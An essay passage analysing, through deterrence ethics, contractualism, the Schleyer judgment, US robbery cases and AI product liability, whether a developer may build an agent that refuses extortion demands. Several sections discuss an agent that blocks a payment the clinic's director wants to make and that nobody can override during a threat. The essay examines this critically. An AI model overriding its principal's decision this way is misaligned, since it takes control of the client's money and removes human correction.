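These figures are invented. Suppose the extortioner publishes the clinic's records with probability 0.8 after a refusal and 0.2 after a payment. If the clinic pays, each attack costs $200,000 in ransom plus an expected $400,000 in harm to the patients, for a total of $600,000. If it refuses, each attack costs an expected $1.6 million in harm to the patients. Refusing costs less overall only if it cuts attacks to below 37.5% of their former rate, because $600,000 is 37.5% of $1.6 million.

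Now suppose extortioners attack a clinic that pays with a 10% chance each year, and one that refuses with a 3% chance.

| Expected cost per year | Clinic pays | Clinic refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom, paid by the clinic | $20,000 | $0 |
| Harm to the patients | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $48,000 |

The policy saves $12,000 a year overall, but the clinic saves $20,000 while the patients lose an extra $8,000, or $1.60 each. The patients gain only if attacks fall below 25% of their former rate (0.2 divided by 0.8). Between 25% and 37.5%, the policy is better overall but worse for the patients.

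Both thresholds depend heavily on how often payment prevents publication. If the extortioner always publishes after a refusal and never after a payment, attacks have to fall by more than 90% before refusing is cheaper overall, and the patients can't gain. If he publishes 60% of the time even after a payment, a fall of just over 12.5% makes refusing cheaper overall, and a fall of just over 25% makes the patients better off.

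The table also counts damage at only one clinic. Each avoided attack that moves to a clinic that pays does $600,000 of damage there, so the saving disappears once about 29% of them move. The record from kidnapping and ransomware gives no reliable estimate of either the fall in attacks or the number that move, so a developer can't assume that its policy passes.

### Judging the rule and judging the act

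Even if the policy passes, the director can still point out that paying would be $1 million better today. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, offers a reply by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying a particular action that falls under it. He used the distinction to defend utilitarianism against familiar objections about punishment and promises.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the good consequences of promising justify the practice, not each decision made under it. A person's reason for doing something may be that he promised to, while the reason people should keep promises may be that promising has good consequences. The practice would be much less useful if it let people break promises whenever doing so was best on the whole.

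Exceptions cause the same problem for a refusal policy. Under the invented figures, an agent that refuses "unless paying would be cheaper this time" would pay every time, so its policy would not deter extortioners.

This reply doesn't work for every refusal policy. A finance officer who says "we don't pay" because payments usually turn out badly is following a rule of thumb, and should drop it when there is good evidence that a payment will work. Rawls's argument helps only a developer whose policy would stop deterring people if it allowed such exceptions. The rule against paying extortioners also exposes the patients to harm, whereas the rule against breaking promises protects the person who received the promise. Rawls's distinction explains why a good rule might require an act with bad consequences, but not why the patients should suffer them.

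### Intentions that are good to form and bad to carry out

Philosophers argued about a more extreme version of this problem during the Cold War. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and achieve nothing that could justify their deaths. Kavka argues that forming the intention is right even though carrying it out would be wrong. This contradicts the plausible principle that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. He thinks the principle fails here because an intention can have "autonomous effects", meaning it influences other people whether or not anyone acts on it.

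A clinic that intends to refuse doesn't threaten to harm anyone, so its position is much easier to defend than the nation's. But like the nation, the clinic forms an intention in order to influence others, and it may regret having to carry that intention out.

There are two ways to avoid Kavka's conclusion. Anthony Kenny held that if using nuclear weapons is wrong, intending to use them is wrong too. David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if the intention is rational, carrying it out is rational too. If the same is true of morality, a developer who had justified its refusal policy would not have to defend the refusal separately to the patients.

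Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, sides with Kavka. Gauthier had claimed that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis replies that they can, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. Gauthier later retreated. According to Duncan MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory counts it as rational to keep both assurances and deterrent threats, while his 1994 theory covers only assurances. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier says his argument sometimes departs significantly from his earlier work. The change makes sense, because people who keep their word to each other can all end up better off, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat has already suffered the harm it was meant to prevent and now adds to it.

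Lewis's position seems right, so the developer can't defend the refusal merely by defending the policy. But he notes that carrying out a deterrent intention sometimes serves a purpose, for example when someone has staked a reputation on it. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the agent and each saves $12,000 a year overall because of its reputation. Losing that reputation for a year would cost them $12 million. Refusing costs $1 million more than paying today, so it is worthwhile if paying has more than about an 8% chance of destroying the reputation for a year.

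This would be a good argument if the $12,000 were a saving for patients. On the invented figures it isn't, because the policy also leaves patients at the other clinics slightly worse off. The refusal would add $1.2 million to the expected losses of this clinic's patients in order to protect other clinics' money.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes another possibility, which he calls blameless wrongdoing. In his example, Clare can give her child a benefit or give a stranger a much larger one, and she chooses her child out of love. A consequentialist might say that she acts wrongly but isn't to blame, because it would be wrong for her to lose the love that made her do it. A developer could similarly say that an agent disposed to refuse was the best one to build, even though it sometimes does the wrong thing.

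Parfit's excuse works better for Clare than for an AI developer. Clare can't temporarily stop loving her child, and a person who could would be a worse parent. A developer has much more control over what it builds. To use the excuse, it would have to show that it couldn't have built an agent with better exceptions to its refusal policy, or that such an agent would have failed to deter threats.

### What could the developer say to the person harmed?

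Adding up everyone's gains and losses lets a gain to the clinic outweigh a loss to the patients. Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed, doesn't allow this. It holds that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people may object only on their own behalf. A million people's headaches therefore can't outweigh one person's death. But contractualists disagree about what counts as a person's objection when nobody yet knows who will suffer.

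Johann Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which discounts each person's objection to a harm by how unlikely they are to suffer it. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes his main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick would choose it even though about 1,000 children will die, because it is in every child's interest at the time of the choice. Ex post contractualists would choose the vaccine that saves every child, because they give full weight to the harm that somebody will almost certainly suffer.

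Frick's reasoning could support a refusal policy in the hostage variant. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the agent, and a hostage-taker injures the hostage with probability 0.8 after a refusal and 0.2 after a payment. If the clinics pay and there are 100 hostage-takings a year, 20 hostages will be injured. If they refuse and the number of hostage-takings falls to 20, 16 will be injured. The developer could truthfully tell each of the 16 that the policy had made them safer before anyone knew whom the threateners would choose. If the number falls only to 30, 24 will be injured, and the developer can't truthfully tell them that the policy had made them safer.

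In the data case, the same justification depends on who gets the savings. If the clinic passes on its $20,000 through lower fees, each patient gains $4 and loses $1.60. If the clinic keeps the money, each patient loses $1.60 and gains nothing.

Rüger objects that Frick gives too much weight to ignorance. In one of his examples, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the weakest box, he will kill Zeta, the hostage inside. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass will save the people inside but leave them disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. Contractualists agree that you should save Zeta. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weakest one. Each hostage then has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, which is worth about 9.6, so Frick's view favours letting the villain kill whoever is there.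 Rüger sees no reason why being unable to see the victim should change the answer.

A developer writing a refusal policy doesn't know whom it will harm, much like someone looking at opaque boxes. Once a threatener takes a hostage, everyone knows who will suffer, and Frick's view gives priority to identified people over unidentified ones. A developer who accepts this view could therefore approve the policy in advance and then support the hostage's plea for an exception. This is close to Kavka's problem, and it means the developer cannot justify both making and keeping a promise never to give in.

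In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer instead suggests discounting objections for objective risk but not for mere ignorance. On this view, it would matter whether the threatener had already chosen the victim. A developer who wrote the policy years earlier could probably still discount the victim's objection, but one who decides after the kidnapping could not, even without knowing the hostage's name.

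Endörfer (2025) defends the ex post view in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. He asks whether a practice makes it almost certain that at least one person will suffer serious harm. A clinic with a 2.4% chance each year of a threat being carried out might reply that no such harm was likely, but a developer supplying 1,000 such clinics should expect about 24 threats to be carried out each year.

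A refusal that leads to harm doesn't necessarily make the policy unjustified. Endörfer points out that we let ambulances break traffic rules in emergencies even though they will sometimes kill people. This is acceptable if more people would die otherwise, but not if the ambulances are delivering cold medicine. A refusal policy that reduces injuries from 20 to 16 could pass a similar test, but one that increases them to 24 while saving the clinics money would fail it.

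Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are really forms of aggregation, and that the rest would forbid almost everything people do. Counting injured hostages does look a lot like aggregation, but the choice of which harms to count still makes a practical difference. If money can't outweigh serious injury, a policy covering threats to people must meet the patients' threshold of 25%, not just the easier threshold of 37.5%.

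### When nobody can change the AI's answer

A developer might say that it made only one decision, when it designed the agent, and that people should judge it on that decision alone. *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (Finkelstein and Katz, 2008) examines a similar argument about a homeowner who threatens to shoot a thief. Shooting someone to save a television is normally wrong. If the homeowner installs a spring gun, which fires automatically, the threat and the shooting both result from that single act, and the chance of deterring thieves might justify it. A homeowner with an ordinary gun has to make a second decision, whether to shoot, after the threat has failed and shooting can no longer deter this thief.

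An agent that nobody can override is more like the spring gun. But Finkelstein and Katz doubt that the distinction matters much, because a person can become almost as automatic as a machine by refusing to reconsider. They suggest judging the threat and its execution as a package, which must be proportionate to what it protects. Nobody may threaten a nuclear strike to keep trespassers off a lawn, however small the chance of having to carry it out.

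It is fair to judge the developer on the policy's design, as long as the judgment takes into account the harm that refusals will foreseeably lead to and the choice to make the policy impossible to change during a threat. That choice makes the policy more credible, but it prevents anyone from correcting a mistake, such as when the agent refuses a legitimate supplier or faces a danger the developer never considered.

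A developer that can't intervene during a threat can usually update the agent afterwards, so keeping the policy for another year is a new decision. A developer with 1,000 clients should be able to tell whether they face 100 attacks a year or 30. If attacks haven't fallen enough, it can no longer defend the policy with its original forecast. A developer with ten clients would expect at most one attack a year under either policy, so it would learn much less from its own records.

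### The Schleyer case

On 5 September 1977, members of the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the country's employers' association, and murdered the people escorting him. The kidnappers threatened to kill Schleyer unless the government released eleven named prisoners and let them leave the country. Schleyer's son asked the Federal Constitutional Court, on his father's behalf, to order the federal government and four state governments to comply.

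The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (1977) rejected Schleyer's application the day after a closed hearing. The court accepted that the German constitution gives the state a comprehensive duty to protect every human life, including from unlawful attacks by others, but held that the authorities must normally decide how to fulfil it. They might have to take a particular measure if nothing else could protect life effectively, but the court did not think this was such a case.

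The court reasoned that the state must protect all its citizens as well as each individual, so it has to be free to respond to the circumstances of each threat. It added that if the constitution fixed the state's response in advance, terrorists could predict it and the state could not protect its citizens. For the same reasons, the right to equal treatment did not require the same decision in every kidnapping, so a government that released prisoners for one hostage would not have to do so for the next.

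The kidnappers killed Schleyer two days later. The government could still have released the prisoners, because the court had not ordered it to refuse. The judgment therefore supports a government's freedom to refuse, but the court did not rule that refusing was the right decision.

The court's reasoning also gives awkward support to anyone defending an announced refusal policy, because such a policy makes the response completely predictable. The court's worry about predictability is easiest to understand when terrorists can predict that the state will give in. If they can predict a refusal, those who only want the prisoners released have less reason to take a hostage. But the court's reasoning also applies to a fixed refusal, which would prevent the authorities from responding to the circumstances, even when giving in was the only way to save someone.

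Leaving an extortioner unsure whether anyone will pay deters him much less than convincing him that nobody will. If he thinks he has a one in ten chance of getting $200,000, he expects $20,000 on average, which is 40 times the $500 that access to a hacked network might cost.

A developer could make an agent unpredictable by having it pay at random, but it would be very hard to explain to an injured hostage that the agent had refused to pay because of a random number. It would be better for the agent to pass some threats to a person who can examine the facts. This is closer to what the court wanted, although the court was trusting public authorities with a constitutional duty to protect life. A software company has no such duty to a clinic's patients, which is a reason to give it less discretion over their safety than the court gave the government.

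### What a justified policy may still owe its victims

If Lewis is right that a policy and an act need separate judgements, the developer still has obligations to the victims even after showing that its policy was reasonable. They can reasonably expect more of an explanation than "our policy is not to pay". The developer should be able to say how much it expected the policy to reduce attacks, what evidence it had, and why it did not allow an exception for their case. A developer that never estimated the reduction can't give this explanation, and its policy was probably not justified.

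The developer may also owe the victims an expression of regret. Endörfer suggests that we may have a duty to apologise to people harmed by a permissible practice, or to show some other appropriate attitude. A developer can sincerely regret an injury without admitting that it should have built the agent differently. A person from the company should express this regret, because an automatic message from the agent would hardly count.

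Exceptions are more difficult because they can attract threats. If the developer announces that its agent will pay to save a life, an extortioner who would have stolen records may take a hostage instead. But a policy with no exception for lives needs much stronger evidence that it deters threats, since the harm is worse and money can't undo it. Referring these threats to a person is a reasonable compromise. It encourages extortioners less than a promise to pay, because payment isn't guaranteed, but it still allows a payment that could save the hostage.

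Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate him, and everyone under the flight path had a one in a million chance of such an injury. The airlines could pay each person 50 cents in advance and nothing after an accident. Both payments have the same expected value, so a person who doesn't mind risk has no reason to prefer the larger one after an injury. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents had settled the matter, and he considers this a serious problem for ex ante contractualism. A clinic that gave its patients a small discount in exchange for the risk of being taken hostage would be open to the same objection.

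For leaked records, the discount is less objectionable, because the loss is only $400 and all the patients suffer it at once. On the invented figures, paying each patient about $67 after a leak would leave them no worse off on average than if the clinic paid ransoms. The clinic's savings would cover about $167 each, so full compensation of $400 would require additional money from a source that doesn't make the next threat more profitable.

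But compensation can't justify every risk. Endörfer gives the example of someone who loads five of a revolver's six chambers, fires at a stranger's leg, and compensates the stranger if the gun goes off. This is wrong even if the compensation is generous. Similarly, a developer that adopted a refusal policy without good evidence that it would protect anyone could still have treated its victims badly, even if it compensated them in full.

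## Does the law require anyone to give in to a criminal's demand?

United States law generally doesn't require anyone to give in to a criminal's demand. Several courts have held that a business doesn't have to hand money to a robber, even to protect a customer held at gunpoint. If the clinic's director had refused to pay the extortioner, these cases would probably protect the clinic from a claim that it should have paid. They are much less helpful to a developer whose agent refused while the director wanted to pay.

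### The Kentucky Fried Chicken robbery

In 1993, a robber put a gun to Kathy Brown's back in a Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in Redondo Beach, California, where she was the only customer. She gave him her wallet. He then told the cashier to open the till, but she said she had to fetch a key from the back of the restaurant. He pushed the gun harder into Brown's back and said he would shoot her unless the cashier "quit playing games". Brown screamed at the cashier to open the till, the cashier did, and the robber fled with the money. The Los Angeles Times' *Store Employees Not Bound to Obey Robbers, Court Says* reported that the delay lasted about two minutes, and that Brown had heart palpitations afterwards and a bruise from the gun.

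Brown sued the restaurant for negligence, so she had to show that it owed her a duty of care and breached it by acting unreasonably. Judges decide whether a duty exists, while juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it. The restaurant asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that it had no duty to obey a robber. The trial court refused, and the Court of Appeal agreed with Brown. It cited local police leaflets advising people never to refuse an armed robber's demand for money, and it called the burden of complying "slight".

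In the California Supreme Court's *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court* (1997), four of the seven justices sided with the restaurant. Justice Baxter wrote for the majority that a duty to comply with a robber's demands would encourage robbers to take hostages. He wasn't convinced that robbers would remain unaware of such a duty, and he saw no basis for concluding that compliance prevents injuries. He also thought that a duty to surrender property to a robber would be inconsistent with the right to defend one's property, which California's constitution and civil code both recognise.

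The ruling covers only a simple refusal to hand over property. The majority declined to say what would happen if an employee fought a robber or provoked him into hurting someone. The ruling also didn't address Brown's claims about poor security and training, because the restaurant had asked the higher courts to decide only whether it had to comply.

The line between refusing and resisting isn't always obvious. One of the dissenting justices noted that the cashier was lying about the key, but the majority still treated her conduct as a refusal. An AI agent that declines to pay is clearly refusing, but one that falsely promises to pay in order to keep the extortioner waiting might be resisting.

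### The dissents

Justice Mosk thought that whether a business has to give in depends on the facts. He objected that under the majority's rule, a business never has to give up property to protect its customers, no matter how trivial the property, how many customers are in danger, or how grave the robber's threat. He also noticed a tension in the majority's reasoning. The majority expected knowledge of the law to deter robbers, which assumes that they decide rationally, but also implied that they are unpredictable.

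Justice Kennard, joined by Justice Werdegar, argued that the majority had asked the wrong question. Everyone agreed that the restaurant had a duty to take reasonable steps to protect Brown from a foreseeable attack, and Kennard thought a jury should decide whether the cashier had met that duty. She pointed out that a court could turn any dispute about careless conduct into one about duty, for example by asking whether a driver had a "duty" to brake sooner. This would create a fixed rule that ignores the circumstances. Leaving the question to juries also lets them revise what counts as a reasonable precaution as technology changes.

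Brown might have lost under Kennard's approach too. Kennard thought it would usually be reasonable to refuse at first and then give in when the robber repeated his demand, because people in a robbery have to decide quickly and under great stress.

### Other robberies

The majority drew its argument about hostages partly from the Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Boyd v. Racine Currency Exchange, Inc.* (1973). In 1970, a robber held a pistol to the head of a customer, John Boyd, and told the teller, Blanche Murphy, that he would kill Boyd unless she handed over the money or opened the door. Murphy, who was behind bulletproof glass, dropped to the floor, and the robber shot Boyd dead.

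Boyd's widow sued, and the court held that the business had no duty to comply. It said it was speculative at best that giving in would have saved Boyd. It also reasoned that if hostages or their families could sue a business for refusing, robbers would know this and have more leverage. The court admitted that the result might seem "harsh and unjust", but it refused to give the criminal "another weapon in his arsenal". Justice Goldenhersh dissented, calling the majority's view that nothing could have saved Boyd "pure conjecture".

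If the law made whoever refused a demand pay for all the harm that followed, extortioners could demand more. On the clinic case's original assumptions, refusing would cost the clinic $2 million in damages, so it would save money by paying any smaller demand. An extortioner who had planned to ask for $200,000 could ask for almost ten times as much. Kennard's approach would give the extortioner less leverage, because a jury could decide that refusing to pay $1.9 million was reasonable.

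Of these cases, *Boyd* also comes closest to a dispute about a refusal policy. The widow alleged that the business had a policy of protecting its money above all else, including its customers' lives, and that it had deliberately hidden this policy from them. The court assumed her allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether a claim can go ahead, and still dismissed the case. This helps a developer with an unannounced refusal policy only a little, because the court never discussed the policy separately.

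Other courts have excused people who did more than refuse a demand. In *Vandermost v. Alpha Beta Co.* (California, 1985), a cashier locked the till and ran to the kitchen, and the robber then shot a customer in the arm. The court found the connection between the cashier's conduct and the injury "tenuous" and put the moral blame on the robber. In *Adkins v. Ashland Supermarkets* (Kentucky, 1978), shop workers disobeyed and quarrelled with an armed robber, who killed one person and wounded two others. The court held that they had a right to resist, verbally or physically. According to the California Supreme Court, most courts that had considered active resistance allowed it, and no state required compliance.

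Two cases, however, suggest that the law may sometimes require a person to give in. In *Genovay v. Fox* (New Jersey, 1958), a gunman held staff and customers hostage at a bowling alley and told the owner to open the safe. The owner hid some of the cash in a closet and told the gunman to take the rest from a box bolted to the safe. While the gunman hesitated, one hostage tackled him and was killed, and another was injured wrestling with him. When the injured hostage sued, an appeals court held that a jury should weigh the value of frustrating the robbery against the danger to the hostages. New Jersey's highest court later reversed the decision on other grounds.

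The other is *Kelly v. the Kroger Company* (1973), in which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Kansas law. Robbers made a supermarket manager open the safe, which set off an alarm at the police department but not in the shop. The police arrived, and one of the robbers seized a customer as a hostage and later killed her. The company had warned its employees in a pamphlet not to do anything that might startle a robber. The court held that the customer's husband should have a chance to prove that using the alarm was negligent, but it did not itself find negligence.

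The case against people who refuse a demand is therefore strongest when they do something that increases the danger, such as calling the police or encouraging hostages to fight back. The patients complain only that the agent didn't pay.

### When the resistance is built in

Human employees refused in most of these cases, but in *Bence v. Crawford Savings & Loan Association* (Illinois, 1980), the resistance came partly from an electronic door. The robbers could leave only if an employee pressed a buzzer to open it. Nobody did, and the robbers panicked and shot and killed a customer, Stanislava Bence. As the California Supreme Court explains, the Illinois court thought it would be unfair if using such a door made the business liable for the robbers' crimes.

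Like the agent's refusal policy, the door was chosen before anyone knew who would be in danger. But the employees could still have pressed the buzzer, while the clinic's director can't make the agent pay. The claim was also against the business that used the door, not the company that made it, so the case supports a clinic that knowingly installed a threat-resistant agent more strongly than it supports the agent's developer.

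The alarm in *Kelly* was also built in, and it went off automatically when the manager obeyed the robbers and opened the safe. The two cases came from different states, and *Kelly* decided only that the claim could go ahead, so they don't establish a firm rule. Still, a developer would probably find it easier to defend an agent that only withholds payment than one that pretends to pay while helping the police trace the extortioner.

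### When a company's own policy helps create a duty

A company that tells its staff to give in may be worse off in court than one that gives no instructions. In the Tenth Circuit's *Massie v. Godfather's Pizza, Inc.* (1988), two men forced Mary Massie and her shift supervisor, James Head, back to the restaurant where they worked in Salt Lake City. Head knew that the safe held only $500 and could open it, but he told the men that he couldn't. One of them made clear that they would sexually assault Massie if they got no money. Head agreed to open the safe only after both men had raped her.

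The company's manual told employees to "do exactly what the criminal says" in a robbery. But the manual was kept in a locked office, and Head testified that he hadn't known about the written policy. A jury found the company negligent and awarded Massie $236,000, which the trial judge reduced to $210,000. The appeals court upheld the award. Under Utah law, the company already had a duty to act reasonably, and the court agreed with the trial judge that the company had also "created its own duty to the public" by writing the policy.

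Volokh doubts that courts should use a company's own policies to decide whether it has a duty, although he accepts that they may help show that it foresaw a harm or breached a duty. If a safety policy makes a company easier to sue, its lawyers may advise it not to write one. After the Kentucky Fried Chicken ruling, the Los Angeles Times reported a similar worry from Brown's lawyer, who feared that restaurants might stop training staff not to resist robbers. The restaurant's lawyer replied that they would continue, because nobody wants a customer or employee to get hurt.

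How *Massie* applies to a developer depends on what the developer promises in its policy. Suppose it promises that the agent will pass any threat to someone's life to a person within five minutes, but the agent tells nobody and a hostage is injured. The developer would be in much the same position as Godfather's Pizza, which recognised the danger and wrote down what to do about it, but didn't make sure that its instructions were followed. A policy of always refusing contains no such promise, so it doesn't suggest that anyone could rely on the agent for protection.

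Together, *Boyd* and *Massie* could encourage developers to promise as little as possible and keep quiet about refusal, which would leave clinics less able to prepare for a threat.

### The right to defy criminal demands

Volokh sees the robbery cases as examples of a broader right to refuse criminals' demands without being liable for what the criminals do next. He accepts that people must often stop an activity that endangers their neighbours. For example, a business that attracts rats may have to close or move if it can't keep them off its neighbours' land. But he argues that if the law makes a business close because arsonists threaten it, other people learn that threats work, while closing a business because of rats doesn't encourage more rats to come. He adds that obeying a criminal affronts a person's dignity in a way that dealing with rats doesn't.

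Esper and Keating (2006), in *Abusing “Duty”*, objected that the Kentucky Fried Chicken ruling put the store's interest in "perhaps $150" above the lives of even a large number of customers. Volokh quotes this objection and replies that the court was also trying to protect the lives that further robberies would endanger. He thinks the cashier's refusal was about not obeying a criminal rather than about the money.

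The objection is stronger than this reply allows. The court had no evidence that a duty to comply would lead to more robberies, and Volokh himself doubts that it would have made much practical difference. He expects robbers to assume that a cashier fears being killed more than being fired for breaking the store's rules. His argument therefore relies mainly on dignity, but it is hard to see why a cashier's dignity should always outweigh a customer's life, particularly when the customer is begging her to open the till. Volokh answers that the law shouldn't enforce a criminal's orders, whatever we think the cashier morally ought to do.

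Volokh accepts a possible exception for people who have expressly agreed to meet such demands, such as an insurer that has promised to pay a ransom. He also distinguishes between obeying criminals and taking precautions against them. A medical clinic with no duty to pay an extortioner could therefore still be liable for failing to protect its patients' records. In 2020, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that victims of a mass shooting at a Planned Parenthood clinic could pursue a claim that the clinic should have had better security. The dissenters warned that people who threaten abortion clinics could use such claims to make the clinics too expensive to run, and Volokh is unsure how to resolve this problem.

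### Is there a duty to pay a ransom?

In 2022, Volokh found no case law on whether an employer must pay a ransom for a kidnapped employee, or whether a company must pay hackers who threaten to release its customers' data. The clinic would face almost exactly the second question if its director had refused to pay. He thinks the reasoning of the Kentucky Fried Chicken case would protect the company, provided it had taken reasonable care of the data beforehand.

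He also thinks the argument about incentives may be stronger here than in a robbery, because kidnappers and ransomware gangs are more likely to plan carefully. The kidnapping studies partly support him, but data theft is so cheap that protecting refusers from lawsuits may not be enough to discourage ransomware gangs.

Volokh considers two differences between ransoms and robberies but doesn't think either should change the legal answer. People facing a ransom demand usually have longer to think, so they may deserve less leniency than a frightened cashier. But a ransom can run to millions of dollars, which makes a duty to pay much more burdensome.

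Volokh thinks the right to defy criminals also covers people who have had plenty of time to decide. He cites a Georgia case in which he filed a brief supporting an abortion clinic. The clinic's neighbours had won $1.5 million after arguing that its presence put them at risk of violent attacks. An appeals court overturned the award in 2021, partly because similar claims could threaten many other lawful but controversial businesses. The ruling suggests that a considered decision to defy criminals can deserve protection, but the clinic was defending its own right to operate.

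### Does the rule protect an AI developer?

The incentive argument is stronger for an AI developer than for a cashier. Justice Kennard doubted that the majority's ruling would make employees more willing to refuse, since a robber could hurt them too. An AI agent is in no such danger, and its developer can take legal advice before deciding how it should respond. If courts made developers pay for the harm that follows a refusal, many would probably build agents that give in to threats, which would make their clients easy targets.

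But the $200,000 is the clinic's, so any right to refuse to hand it over belongs to the clinic, not the developer. Suppose that in the Kentucky Fried Chicken robbery, the cashier had tried to open the till and a guard from an outside security firm had held it shut. It would be odd for the guard to argue that nobody has to surrender their property to a robber, because the restaurant was trying to surrender its own. None of these robbery cases involves an outsider who stopped the business from complying. A court could therefore accept the ruling and still hold that a developer must not obstruct a client who wants to pay.

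The developer might answer that a duty not to obstruct the clinic would have the same effect as a duty to comply, because the extortioner would get his money either way. That is a fair objection about incentives, but not about dignity, because the clinic's director would still be free to refuse.

The developer also had time to consider its decision. Under Kennard's approach, a jury could allow for the stress of a robbery when judging a cashier, but would have no reason to do the same for a company that spent months designing its product. The jury could ask what evidence the company had that refusal would deter threats, and why the agent treated a threat to a hostage's life in the same way as a threat to publish records. If the majority's approach applied to developers at all, it would let the developer avoid these questions, because it doesn't depend on the refuser having acted in a hurry.

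A developer that promised to carry out the clinic's payment instructions would be in a weaker position, like the insurer in Volokh's exception, which gives up its freedom to refuse by agreeing to pay. But that promise would be to the clinic, so it wouldn't necessarily give the patients a claim of their own.

A more basic problem for the patients is that the developer may not owe them a duty of care at all. The restaurant had a duty to protect Brown because she was a customer on its premises. Patients usually don't visit a developer's premises and may never have dealt with the developer. American law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, so the patients can't simply argue that the developer could have saved them by letting the agent pay. The clinic has a much closer relationship with the patients, but it wanted to pay, and under the Kentucky Fried Chicken ruling it probably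 wouldn't have had to.

The patients would do better to argue that the developer created a risk by blocking the payment. Volokh quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, under which people ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's wrongdoing. Because the duty concerns physical harm, it would help an injured hostage more than the 5,000 patients, whose losses are financial. Courts can also limit the duty for policy reasons under the Restatement, and the developer would cite the robbery cases to argue for a limit. Courts in Hawaii and Alaska have disagreed about a similar limit for people accused of provoking a violent husband who then attacked others.

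The robbery cases should protect a developer whose client knew about the refusal policy and could have paid in some other way, because that developer did little more than decline to help. They are a poor defence for a developer that secretly took control of the clinic's money, especially if a hostage's life was at stake. A court that wanted to avoid giving extortioners more leverage could still require the developer to take reasonable precautions, such as having the agent report any threat to the director immediately. This wouldn't oblige anyone to obey the extortioner, although a director with another bank account might well decide to pay him.

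## Can a user claim that an AI that refused was defectively designed?

A claim for defective design is about what the developer sold, whereas the robbery cases were about whether anyone must obey a criminal. Under product liability law, a maker can be liable to people injured by its defective product even if it took reasonable care. A claimant must show that the agent is a product, that its design was defective, that the defect caused the loss, and that the law compensates for that kind of loss. An injured hostage could plausibly show all of this. The clinic and the 5,000 patients would probably fail on the last point because they lost only money. The clinic would do better to sue for breach of contract.

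### Is the agent a product?

The most useful American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer killed himself after months of talking to chatbot characters on the Character A.I. app, and his mother sued the company behind it. The company argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated her product liability claims. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app itself, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Besides objecting to what the characters said, the mother complained that the app didn't check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and the judge treated complaints of this second kind as being about design.

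This reasoning applies well to a refusal policy. The patients object to the agent's refusal to release the clinic's money, not to anything it wrote, so their complaint is about how the software works. The company in *Garcia* also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, and a blocked payment looks even less like speech.

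The judge also found that the mother had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company was in a position to control. This reasoning could help victims who sue the developer for negligence, since the developer controls the refusal policy even though it doesn't control the extortioner.

But *Garcia* is one trial judge's ruling on whether a case could go ahead. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The article also describes whether AI is a product as still unsettled after the ruling, although the order does answer that question for claims about design.

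Developers still dispute that AI systems are products. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, which OpenAI calls a "software based service" in its filings (The National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, again arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). By late November, the claimants had amended their suits and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

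A victim who loses this argument could still sue for negligent design, but would have to prove that the developer was careless. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, even though the court would not extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Proposals in Congress might change some of this. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes an October 2026 bill that would make developers liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by their agents. Senator Hawley said the law should treat AI agents as products, but his bill wouldn't cover an agent that refuses to pay. A draft House bill from the same month would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026,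 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, senators have also discussed a duty of care for developers, but it would concern "catastrophic risks", which would hardly include the leak of one clinic's records.

### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the things the directive covers. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An agent sold before then falls under rules from 1985 that don't mention software.

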